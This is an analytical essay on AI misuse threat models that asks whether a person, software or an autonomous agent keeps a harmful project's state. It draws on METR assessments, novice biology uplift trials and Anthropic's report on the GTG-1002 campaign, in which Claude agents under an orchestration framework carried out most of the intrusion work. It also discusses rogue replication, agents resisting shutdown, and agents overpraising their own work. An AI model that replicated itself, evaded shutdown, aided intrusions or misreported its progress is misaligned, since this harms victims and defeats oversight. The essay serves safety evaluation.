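# Who holds state in AI misuse threat models: a human operator or an autonomous agent

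## What state is and who can hold it

A threat model describes how a particular harm could come about, including who acts, what steps the work takes, and what each step needs. In AI safety, threat models guide decisions about which abilities to test for before a company releases a model. Many of the harms they cover, such as building a weapon or breaking into a well-defended network, could take days or weeks of work. Throughout that time, someone or something has to keep track of the project's state: which steps are finished, which attempts failed, which passwords and materials are in hand, and what comes next. In some threat models, a person does this and asks the AI for advice. In others, an AI agent, meaning a model that uses tools in a loop with little or no supervision, has to do it alone.

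An assessor should read a test result differently depending on whether a person or the model keeps track of the work. Suppose a model reliably loses track of a project after a few hours. This is fairly reassuring if the model would have to run a long project by itself, but it is very weak evidence of safety if a person is there to keep track instead.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own, tested OpenAI's November 2025 model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and estimated its 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to almost six hours. (A 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time.) Using aggressive assumptions about OpenAI's progress, METR projected a worst case of about 13 and a half hours by April 2026. It judged even that very unlikely to be enough for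 rogue replication, in which AI systems acquire and keep the resources they need to run independently of humans, and evade shutdown. Such an agent would have to stay ahead of police and fraud-prevention teams, and METR expected this to take much more robustness than agents on that trend would have.

METR stated that it had not assessed misuse, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. Its argument doesn't apply to them, because a person who keeps notes and returns every evening with a new question may only need the model to be useful for twenty minutes at a time.

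Even in the autonomous case, a time horizon does not measure memory alone, since a model may fail a four-hour task because it lost track of something or because the task is hard. Any reassurance that time horizons provide is also temporary. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents inside leading AI companies could by then plausibly start small rogue deployments, meaning sets of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, though the agents could not make these deployments highly robust.

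### The six items of state

State is everything a project must carry from one step to the next. Engineers who build agents usually use the word more narrowly. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) sorts the state that agents keep outside the model into four kinds: details of the current task, records of earlier runs, general knowledge drawn from those runs, and facts about particular users or surroundings. All four are kinds of information, but a harmful project usually needs other things as well.

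The other ingredients appear in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It describes an actor climbing a ladder towards a gate, the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible for that actor. Few actors start at the bottom. A criminal group or a government already has money, materials, access and staff, and AI can add some of the missing rungs, but not all of them. For example, a model may explain how to enrich uranium, but it can't supply the centrifuges.

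Putting the two together gives six items:

- the goal: what the project is for, and what would count as finishing it;
- the record of progress: what worked, what failed, what comes next;
- access and credentials: accounts, passwords, keys, a way into somebody's network;
- physical materials: equipment, reagents, hardware;
- money and compute, compute being processing time on the chips that AI models run on;
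- the running model itself: a working copy of the AI on some machine, and software that keeps calling on it.

A state holder is any person, software, store (such as a database) or AI agent that keeps one of these items between steps. Expertise is a rung on the CSIS ladder but not an item of state here, since it belongs to whoever carries out a step. How much expertise an AI can provide is a question about human uplift, which is how much more a person can accomplish with the AI than without it.

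The sixth item is easy to overlook because users of a commercial chatbot never have to think about it; the company's servers keep the model running. For an AI that nobody wants running, keeping a copy running is a separate task.

### How an agent resumes work it has forgotten

A language model carries nothing over from one call to the next, so, as Zhou and colleagues describe it, something has to reconstruct the continuity. In a chat, software does this by sending the earlier conversation back to the model with each new message. This works only up to the context window, the limit on how much text a model can work from at one time. Quality can slip well before that limit. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", a decline in how accurately models recall information from the window as it fills.

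A session is one continuous exchange or run of a model. When it ends, the model loses everything in its context window. "Each new session begins with no memory of what came before," Anthropic wrote in a post that VentureBeat quoted. A context reset can cause the same loss in the middle of a job, by emptying the window or by condensing its contents into a summary. (Anthropic's engineers use "reset" only for emptying the window and call the summary "compaction".) Either way, the agent keeps only what it or its software saved.

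Agents nevertheless finish projects that take longer than one session. Suppose a small team has an AI agent build a booking website for a village hall over four days. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, which documents a feature that lets Claude models read and write files that persist between sessions, describes a pattern for this kind of work.

On Monday the first session creates a progress log, a checklist of what the site needs (a calendar, payments, cancellations) and a pointer to the script that starts the site, but builds no features. A description of the pattern by AI Engineer, a conference organiser, adds a Git repository (a version history of the code) and a mark against each feature showing whether it passes its tests. On Tuesday a new session starts with no knowledge of Monday. It reads the log and the checklist, builds the calendar, tests it, and updates the log before it ends. Wednesday's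 session reads that the calendar works and that cancellations come next. Sessions continue this way until the website goes up, though none of them ever has the whole project in view.

The files are external memory, meaning anything outside the model that a later session can read. Passing unfinished work from Tuesday's session to Wednesday's is a handoff. The harness is the software that starts each session, gives the model its tools and runs it in a loop. Whenever a developer turns on Anthropic's memory feature, the model automatically receives an instruction to assume that its context could reset at any moment and to write down its progress as it goes.

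The weak point is that the log can be wrong. If Tuesday's session marks a calendar as complete when it doesn't work, Wednesday's session has no memory of the work that would contradict the log. Anthropic therefore advises marking a feature complete only after an end-to-end test. In a later post about harness design, an Anthropic engineer reported that agents tend to praise their own work confidently even when a human can see that it is mediocre, and that having a separate agent check the work helped.

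The agent in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops, even though its software was already summarising long conversations. Two crude measures kept it running for tens of hours. The controlling software restarted the session every hour, after a five-minute warning to update the memory files, and an automatic reply told the agent to carry on whenever it stopped to wait for a user. An assessor watching a single session would have expected it to stall much sooner. However, the automatic reply told the agent to do whatever it wanted, and staying active for hours is easier than making hours of progress on something difficult.

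The memory can also be small. In the training environments of *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (2026), the agent must write a short continuation file before the software clears its context. The new context contains only the location of that file. An agent that writes a poor file, or doesn't open it, loses track of the project even though its workspace is intact.

More storage doesn't solve this problem. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, cites a test in which reliability fell as irrelevant sessions accumulated around the relevant evidence, well before the store was nearly full. How long an agent can stay on task therefore depends partly on the model and partly on the setup it runs in, and how much each matters varies by model. Anthropic's engineer found full resets essential for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up work early as it approached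 what it believed was its context limit, but dropped them for Claude Opus 4.5, which largely didn't do this. A finding that "the model loses the thread" is hard to interpret unless the assessor also reports which harness the model had and what it could write to.

### From a person who holds everything to an agent that does

Both ends of the range appear in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the abilities the company tests for and how it responds to them. Its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry concerns a model that gives meaningful help to novices, people with only basic technical training, in creating known threats. In this case the novice holds all the state, including the goal, the lab notebook, the supplier accounts, the reagents and the money, and consults the AI when a question comes up. The AI company keeps the model running, but the novice decides when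 to use it, and losing one conversation doesn't end the project.

Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) is at the far end. It refers to the capabilities an agent needs to obtain resources, run copies of itself and cope with new obstacles without human help. OpenAI's definition includes surviving, resisting shutdown and acquiring the means to maintain and scale its own operations. Such an agent holds all six items, including its own continued running, which most software does not have to manage.

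OpenAI's "Critical" thresholds fall short of that end because a person can still hold some of the state. One describes novel cyberattacks on hardened targets by a model "given only a high level desired goal", so a person supplies the goal and the model must manage the attack itself. Another describes a model that completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention once somebody has connected it to tools and equipment. In that case, a person may well still hold the materials. These definitions could change. OpenAI was still applying the "without human intervention" test for cyberattacks in August 2026, but The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that month that the company was rewriting the framework.

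Several arrangements lie between the two ends. A harness can keep the record and run the loop while people approve the important steps, as in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. Several agents can read from and write to a shared store, as OpenAI's agents did on a message board before and during their attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. No single agent then has to keep running, provided the store survives. Zhou and colleagues note that shared memory has its own problems, such as deciding who may write to it and how to handle conflicting entries. Or a person can simply launch the work, as with an agent that copies itself after a single prompt. The harness in Anthropic's post is a harmless example. It expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, then had agents build and test the application over several hours, passing their work to one another in files.

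### Different holders for different items

It is tempting to put each threat model at one point on this range and leave it there. Real systems don't sort so neatly, because different holders can keep different items. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes the company's hosted service for long-running agents, is a clear example. A log outside the harness keeps the record of events. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last entry. Login tokens for outside services stay in a vault, and a go-between fetches them when the agent needs one, so the harness never sees them. (Anthropic calls the log itself the "session", which is a different use of the word from the one above.)

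Setting the village hall website between the two extremes shows how the items come apart.

| Item | Novice consulting a chatbot | Village hall website | Self-sustaining agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The novice | The team | The agent |
| Record of progress | The novice's notes and memory | Log, checklist and version history | Files the agent keeps |
| Access and credentials | The novice | A vault the agent can't read | The agent |
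| Physical materials | The novice | None needed | The agent, if the project needs any |
| Money and compute | The novice | The team's account | The agent |
| Running model | The AI company's servers, at the novice's request | The AI company's servers, with a harness to restart sessions | The agent, on machines it has obtained |

An assessor has to ask who holds each item because a weakness in the AI matters only for the items that the AI holds. Poor note-keeping would severely hamper the agent in the last column but barely affect the novice. Who holds an item also matters for countermeasures. If the team cancels the website agent's login token, the agent can't publish any more code, however good its notes are. CSIS makes a similar recommendation, that evaluations report which human interventions and physical constraints remain, but those reports would also need to say who holds each item.

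### Two senses of persistence, and the separate matter of intention

MITRE's *Persistence*, an entry in a reference catalogue of security techniques, defines persistence as the methods intruders use to "keep access to systems across restarts, changed credentials, and other interruptions". This meaning is established in computer security and has little to do with memory. "Persistent access" is the clearer name for it, and it concerns only the third item of state. A "persistence capability" is broader and covers any ability that keeps a project or an agent going over time, such as resuming after a reset, noticing errors or paying for compute.

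An agent's record of its work and its access to a victim's systems can each exist without the other. An agent may resume perfectly from its notes and find that the victim has closed the account it was using. A backdoor may survive every reboot while the agent that planted it has no record of it. A test of one is therefore poor evidence about the other, even when both results appear under the same heading.

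Holding state is also different from wanting the outcome. A harness can store a goal and restart an agent every hour to pursue it, even if only the person who typed the goal has any stake in it. OpenAI's definition of ARA covers an agent that acts "whether when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative". The first case is misuse and the second is loss of control, but the agent needs much the same persistence capabilities in both. METR's assessment examines means, motive and opportunity separately. Evidence that an agent can hold all six items belongs under means, and determining whether it would do so unprompted requires a different kind of evidence.

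## A novice in the laboratory: the person holds the state

To study whether a chatbot helps a novice make a biological weapon, researchers can give novices harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills and compare those who have an AI with those who don't. Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do in biology, ran the largest test of this kind in the summer of 2025. It brought 153 people with very little laboratory experience into a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks.

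*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, would help novices do things they couldn't do with the internet alone. The five tasks were micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Together they stand in for reverse genetics, the process of building a virus from its known genetic sequence. Active Site used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate, so no participant carried out the whole process.

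### How the trial worked and what it found

An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus AI models. All participants had already received four hours of training in using such models. They then attended 39 four-hour laboratory sessions, five days a week. The model group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which initially included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain a weak result.

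Active Site told participants what to achieve and left them to work out which methods to follow and what to ask for. The laboratory was fully equipped, and its inventory included things they didn't need. They could retry each task as often as they liked. They weren't allowed to email, use messaging apps or post on forums, so they couldn't ask a human expert for help. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from.

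The main measure was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The rounded figures in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* show that the model group did better on four of the five individual tasks.

| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
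|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The models seem to have helped most with cell culture. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). It was significant among the 128 people who came to at least 35 laboratory sessions, at 79.7% against 62.5%. However, Hong and colleagues ran a separate test for each task without adjusting for the number of tests, so one result close to the cut-off isn't strong evidence.

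They also broke the last four tasks down into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who reached the fifth step of a task also counts towards the four before it, so a group that starts well will tend to stay ahead for the rest of that task. Still, the lead appeared in all four tasks, which suggests that the models helped people get started and get further even when they didn't finish.

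Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. Under their statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), so the AI models could have reduced success by a quarter or more than doubled it. The team chose this analysis after low completion rates had made their planned comparison uninformative, which is a reason to treat the estimate as a rough guide.

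The planned comparison was uninformative because almost everyone failed. Active Site designed the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks. At the success rates observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is decent evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but poor evidence that there was no effect.

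Even so, most forecasters had expected more from the models. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the results came out. They included biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 27% of the model group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. The virologists were furthest off, predicting 40% for the model group and 30% for the internet group.

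### What the participants carried from day to day

Active Site supplied the goal, but the participants had to keep it in mind for eight weeks and choose which task to work on each day. They also had to keep a schedule, because some tasks took several days and could overlap, virus production could start only after success at cell culture, and RNA quantification couldn't start until the 23rd laboratory session.

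Participants kept track of their progress in their heads and in laboratory notebooks, which the study stored on Google Drive. These records mattered because participants failed often, and people learn very little from a failed attempt unless somebody remembers what they did and what they changed afterwards. On micropipetting, the warm-up task, the median number of attempts needed to succeed was eight with the internet alone and five with models.

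Participants also kept the cultures alive, prepared the samples, and requested what they needed from the inventory. Active Site stocked the laboratory and paid for the study. Participants used the models only during laboratory hours, on laptops and phones that Active Site provided. The AI companies ran the models on their own servers.

The participants didn't hold all six items of state by themselves. Hong and colleagues left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real novice would have to manage, and they warn against concluding that their participants could have done so. But the missing items belonged to the study or to the AI companies, not to an AI agent, so participants could change models halfway through without trouble. When OpenAI's GPT-5 became available on 7 August, six weeks in, anyone who switched to it still had the same cultures, samples and notes.

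The chat software might also have held part of the record, because commercial chatbots often keep old conversations and some carry saved facts about a user into new ones. Hong and colleagues don't report whether chat history or memory carried over between laboratory sessions. They logged the conversations for their own analysis, but those logs don't show whether a participant could reopen an earlier chat or whether a model could draw on it.

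The answer would change how much participants had to retell. If nothing carried over, they had to bring the model up to date every day. If the chats did carry over, they could continue an old one, but only with the same company's models. Participants could switch companies or use several models at once, and Gemini has no access to a conversation with Claude. Either way, the model had no information about the work at the bench unless someone described it or showed it.

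### Resuming from an imperfect report

Participants in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about one every ten minutes. Each time they started a new conversation, they handed the work to a model that had no record of it.

Suppose a participant comes back on Thursday and tells the model that her cells are dying again. She has changed two things since Monday but mentions only one, because she thinks the other doesn't matter. The model can't look at the cells or check what she did on Tuesday. To be useful, it has to detect that her account is incomplete and prompt her for the rest, rather than give a confident explanation based on her guess about what matters.

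An agent's own log may also be wrong, but a coding agent can run the program to see whether it works. A model advising a novice can only rely on her to look again, and she may not know what to look for. Hong and colleagues make a similar point about the answers novices get. Unlike an expert, a novice may lack the background to tell when a suggestion is wrong or to ask a sharper question.

Photographs can help by showing a model something the novice wouldn't think to describe. About 60% of the model group uploaded images to OpenAI's or Google's models. The share who uploaded images to any model may be higher, because Claude's data didn't include uploaded files. But the number of images a participant uploaded didn't predict success at cell culture, and neither did the amount of text they exchanged with the models. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead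 of any single AI model.

The advice also has to stay consistent from one day to the next. If a model recommends one method on Tuesday and a different one on Wednesday, a novice could end up with half of each, even though either would have worked on its own. Using several models at once makes this more likely. A novice can use one model to check another, but then has to decide which is right.

Working from a partial account, diagnosing a problem at second hand and staying consistent all seem important in principle, but the transcripts suggest that the models' errors were a more basic obstacle. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but struggled with molecular cloning, where the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Better recall of the participant's project would not by itself have corrected a wrong sequence. People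 with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without them, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate.

The models may still have coped badly with incomplete reports. Hong and colleagues don't report how often participants left out something important, or how often a model misunderstood where a project stood. Some of the wrong recommendations might have resulted from participants describing the problem poorly. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's co-authors lists going through hundreds of pages to spot wrong advice as a challenge for future trials. Until somebody does that systematically, it is safest to treat wrong answers as a known obstacle and miscommunication about a project's state as a possible one.

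The participants' opinions are at least consistent with this. Between the second and eighth weeks, people who had models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

### Why novices gained more on computer-based tasks

A second study from February 2026 found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems that required only a computer. The problems came from eight sets and ranged from multiple-choice questions about laboratory troubleshooting to long programming tasks.

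Ten participants had mostly non-scientific backgrounds, such as English, communications or film. They worked through many questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long task, either with models or without. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for most multiple-choice questions to 13 hours for the longest task. Every 30 minutes, participants submitted their best answer so far and rated their confidence in it.

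Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, making people roughly three and a half times as accurate. Zhang and colleagues describe this as being "4.16× more accurate", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the figure, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the share of right answers. The model group scored higher on seven of the eight sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory work, the average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277, above the expert baseline of 0.222.

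The choice of models can't account for much of the gap between the two studies, since both used models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants also held the state in both studies. Zhang and colleagues had each participant open a new document for notes, run a timer, and decide when to stop.

The tasks differed in how much state they involved and how easily a participant could pass it on. A written question contains nearly everything that matters, so a novice can paste it into a chat, and paste it into a new one if the first conversation goes badly. In the laboratory, the facts that matter are in a dish, and the novice has to notice them before describing them. Scoring was also more lenient for the written questions, where one right answer counted as a success, while Active Site's main measure required success at three difficult tasks in a row.

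*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. This fairly summarizes the two main results, but the pattern is partly reversed within Active Site's trial. Cell culture, which depends heavily on manual skill and visual judgment, showed the biggest gain. Molecular cloning showed no gain, even though one of the main obstacles was working out sequences and reagents, which is desk work. In the computer-based study, novices scored 0.778 with models and 0.167 without on a programming task about DNA fragments. They had programming experience, which most of Active Site's participants may not have had, and this might explain part of the difference between the studies.

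The longest task set was the only one where models didn't help. On this 13-hour virology task, which had six parts to complete in order, people with models scored 0.534 and people without scored 0.582. This result provides very little evidence about whether the help wears off as a project gets longer and there is more to keep track of. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to having given every participant the key scientific paper, so the internet group no longer had to find it. They also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions, and only about 15 people did the task.

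Models working alone often beat novices who were using models. On a molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 0.492 by itself, while novices with models averaged 0.253. When the whole problem can be written down, putting a novice in charge can make the result worse. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to their models tended to do better, and that about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models.

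### Biological thresholds that name a person

The wording of a developer's threshold determines which of these studies are relevant to it. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is about help given to novices, so both studies are directly relevant to it.

Zhang and colleagues also report that Anthropic's trials with novices for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift at tasks related to acquiring bioweapons. This contributed to Anthropic's decision to place Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections. They add that earlier uplift studies were extremely small, with perhaps eight to ten participants.

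The word "uplift" assumes a person who is being helped. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label, partly because it implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support. In Active Site's main result, for example, slightly fewer people succeeded with models than without.

These thresholds also need a rule about who counts as a novice, and studies define novices differently. Active Site accepted people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a much larger comparison of an unreleased model with ordinary internet access across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. More than 2,000 people registered, and the researchers vetted each on their degree, coursework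 and experience with language models. They ended up with 527 usable teams of non-experts. A graduate student who counts as a non-expert under one set of rules might not under another, and the amount of uplift could easily depend on the rules used.

Hong and colleagues note that there is also no consensus on how much novice uplift is "meaningful", so even a precise estimate of 1.4 wouldn't settle whether a model's uplift was dangerous. Parry and colleagues tried to connect uplift to risk by asking forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with models completed the core tasks, against 5% of those without. The median forecast for a catastrophic human-caused outbreak in 2028 (at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage) then rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. These are guesses about a very rare event, but they suggest that forecasters would treat a fivefold gain in laboratory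 success as roughly doubling the risk.

The co-author writing for METR points out that Active Site's trial directly addressed only one threat model, a novice trying to do laboratory work. Testing whether AI helps a team of experts design something new would be much harder, because experts are harder to recruit than novices and success is harder to define without an established protocol to compare against. State would also be harder to follow, because several people would hold different parts of it.

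### Could the model take over the notebook?

In both groups of Active Site's trial, participants planned their own weeks and kept their own notes, so the trial can't show what would have happened if an AI had done those jobs. The models used are also more than a year old, which is hard to avoid in studies like this. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

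A serious objection is that novices may fail because they plan badly, forget what they tried, and don't know which question to ask next. A better model could plan, keep track of past attempts, and choose the next question for them. Agents can already keep progress logs and resume from them, and a model could run a laboratory project the same way. It would keep the notebook, set the day's work, request a photograph at each stage, and compare it with last week's. The novice would mostly follow instructions. The computer-based study gives this objection some support, since the models there often did better without a novice directing them. Hong and colleagues also say that their results may not predict what happens once developers build further tools around the models.

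Forecasters don't seem to expect a rapid change. After seeing the results, they gave a median prediction that 7% of the model group would complete the core tasks in a repeat with 2026 models, rising to 11% by 2030. But Parry and colleagues asked about the same study design, in which the novice would presumably still keep the notebook, so the forecasts provide little evidence about an AI that runs the project. Testing such an AI would require a third group of participants, whose AI kept the record and planned the work.

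The usual reply is that even if the model kept the record of progress, and perhaps the schedule, the novice would still have to obtain the materials, do the physical work and observe the results. The model's notes would also depend on what she saw and chose to mention. If she reports that a contaminated culture is healthy, every later plan starts from that mistake, however carefully the model keeps its records.

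This reply is convincing for cell culture but weaker where an instrument records the result. In the cloning task, an outside company sequenced participants' samples and returned the results as data within 24 hours. A model could read that data directly instead of relying on a novice's description. The model depends less on the person's observations when more of a project's results arrive in this form.

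Automated laboratories could also reduce the need for a person's hands. Scientific American reported on a project in which OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that builds robot-run laboratories, had an AI model design and refine real biology experiments. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that every AI agent tested on a benchmark that includes laboratory automation beat the median expert. If a novice could use such a laboratory freely, the model might take over most of the planning and record-keeping and much of the physical work.

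That would differ from the arrangement Active Site tested and be much closer to the fully automated cycle in OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for biology. But robots don't remove the need for access, materials and money. Ginkgo's laboratory belongs to a company and has technicians on site, so a novice would have to get an account, pay for the work, and submit an order that staff could inspect and refuse.

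## The GTG-1002 espionage campaign: software holds the state and people approve the steps

In a laboratory, a model depends on the novice to tell it what is happening at the bench. An intruder in a computer network has much less to describe, because nearly everything the intruder learns arrives as text or files that software can save and a model can read directly. People can therefore leave most of the record-keeping to software and still control what happens next.

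Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which software held the state and people approved the steps. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group misusing Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude models write and run programs. It named the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it found, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

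### How Claude and the operators divided the work

Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, the hands-on part of the attacks, while people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

The full report gives two examples of how much time Claude and a person each spent. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness in a target's systems, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, while a person spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results and deciding what to take.

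The human share looks smaller in these examples than in the overall estimate of 10 to 20%. At the middle of each range, the person accounts for about 4 or 5% of the time. Pairing the slowest review with the fastest machine work raises that to only about 14%. The overall estimate presumably includes work that the examples leave out, such as choosing targets.

Anthropic inferred the split between human and AI work from the pace of activity, the number of requests and the patterns of use. It could see only what happened on Claude. If an operator spent an afternoon checking stolen passwords with other tools, that time might not appear in the estimate.

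It is also unclear whether the estimate counts the work of building the system. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called that work the hardest part in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. People had to write the software that ran the campaign, set up its servers and connect Claude to other programs. After that, an operator could enter a target and click a button. Leaving out the setup work makes a system like this look far more autonomous.

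### Who held each item of state

The software that people built, called an orchestration framework, is a harness that did more than usual. It gave tasks to several Claude agents, collected their results and moved each campaign from one phase to the next. The six items of state were divided roughly as follows.

| Item | Holder |
|---|---|
| Goal | The operators, who chose the targets and decided what information to keep |
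| Record of progress | The orchestration software and the files that Claude wrote |
| Access and credentials | Claude's files listed stolen credentials; the operators controlled when the agents could use them |
| Physical materials | None needed beyond ordinary computing equipment |
| Money and compute | The operators, through their servers and their Claude accounts |
| Running model | Anthropic's servers, which the orchestration software called on |

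Unlike the participants in Active Site's trial, who kept the notebooks, GTG-1002's operators could leave the detailed record to software and read a summary when they had a decision to make.

Access to a victim's network could also outlast the campaign that obtained it. Anthropic found evidence suggesting that the operators handed persistent access to other teams once they had the intelligence they wanted. Those teams could have entered the network without using Claude or the software that had found the way in.

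Anthropic controlled only the running model and could cut off access by banning accounts, but a ban doesn't delete files stored elsewhere. The operators could presumably have kept their software and records and connected another model that could read them. This made it important to notify the victims, since changing their passwords would make part of the saved record useless.

### Did the software or Claude keep the record?

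Anthropic says that the orchestration logic "maintained attack state" across multiple sessions. It also says that Claude "maintained persistent operational context across sessions spanning multiple days", so people didn't have to reconstruct progress by hand. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote structured files recording the systems it had found, the credentials and data it had taken, and how far each attack had progressed. These files let work resume after interruptions and pass from one operator to another.

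The three descriptions can all be true, but they suggest different things about Claude's abilities. Claude keeps nothing between calls, so most likely it wrote the files, the software stored them and tracked the current phase, and each new session received what it needed. The "Claude" in "Claude maintained" would then mean Claude together with its files and software.

The term "orchestration logic" is also ambiguous. Anthropic says the framework used Claude to break large jobs into smaller ones and give them to other Claude agents, so the part that decided what came next could have been ordinary code, a Claude agent, or a mix of the two.

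If ordinary code kept track of the whole campaign, Claude only had to finish tasks lasting a few hours and report the results. A model that was bad at managing long projects could still do that, so the campaign would be weak evidence about whether Claude can sustain a long project on its own.

If Claude chose what to write down, and later sessions used those notes to decide what to do next, it showed that it could resume work after a reset, which is a persistence capability. It would have needed to write notes that a session with no other knowledge of the project could follow. This still wouldn't show that Claude could have kept the campaign going alone, since the software kept calling it and people kept approving its next steps.

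To tell these possibilities apart, an assessor would need to know whether the software loaded the notes automatically, what triggered each new phase, and how often a resumed session lost or repeated work. Anthropic says that campaigns resumed "seamlessly" but gives no failure rate. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks, but CyberScoop quoted her as saying that outsiders still didn't know how the chains of agents operated, how often people intervened, or how reliable the results were.

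According to MITRE's catalogue entry for the campaign, dedicated servers held some of the state, supporting "persistent operational state maintenance across campaign sessions". This fits the reading that software held most of the state, but the entry cites Anthropic's report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Anthropic's later analysis, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), also points to the software. It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers counted the attack techniques each account used and scored its risk out of 100. GTG-1002 received the maximum score but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. Guru and colleagues conclude that GTG-1002 stood out because of how it linked the techniques together, and they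 expect the software around a model to become what mainly separates dangerous actors from the rest.

The comparison is useful, but the score also reflects who the actor is and how much harm the activity did or could do, so a state-sponsored group that broke into government agencies would score highly however it orchestrated the work. The technique counts are better evidence, and they show that a list of what a model helped with can look ordinary even when how work is carried from one step to the next is unusual.

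### What people still supplied

The operators chose every target. They then approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, authorised the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and decided which data to take and keep. Klein told CyberScoop that after the agents had listed a target's systems, Claude didn't continue until a person had reviewed the list. He described the campaign as the most autonomous misuse Anthropic had seen, but "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

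The campaign seems to have followed its operators' working hours. According to Klein, the operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to do nothing during a Chinese holiday. The record had to last from Friday evening to Monday morning, but the agents apparently didn't continue the work over the weekend. They may have been waiting for approval, or the operators may have preferred to be present while the agents worked.

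The percentage of time people spent is therefore a poor guide to how much the campaign needed them. Suppose an agent works for four hours, then waits while a person spends two minutes approving its plan. The person contributes less than 1% of the time, but the project stops without that approval. Klein estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, so the campaign saved a lot of labour but still needed an operator.

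The effect of removing the approval points would have depended on why the operators reviewed each step. If they only wanted control over which networks to enter and what to steal, as an espionage agency might, a small change to the software could have made the campaign much more autonomous. But if the reviews were catching serious mistakes, removing them would have made the campaign less effective.

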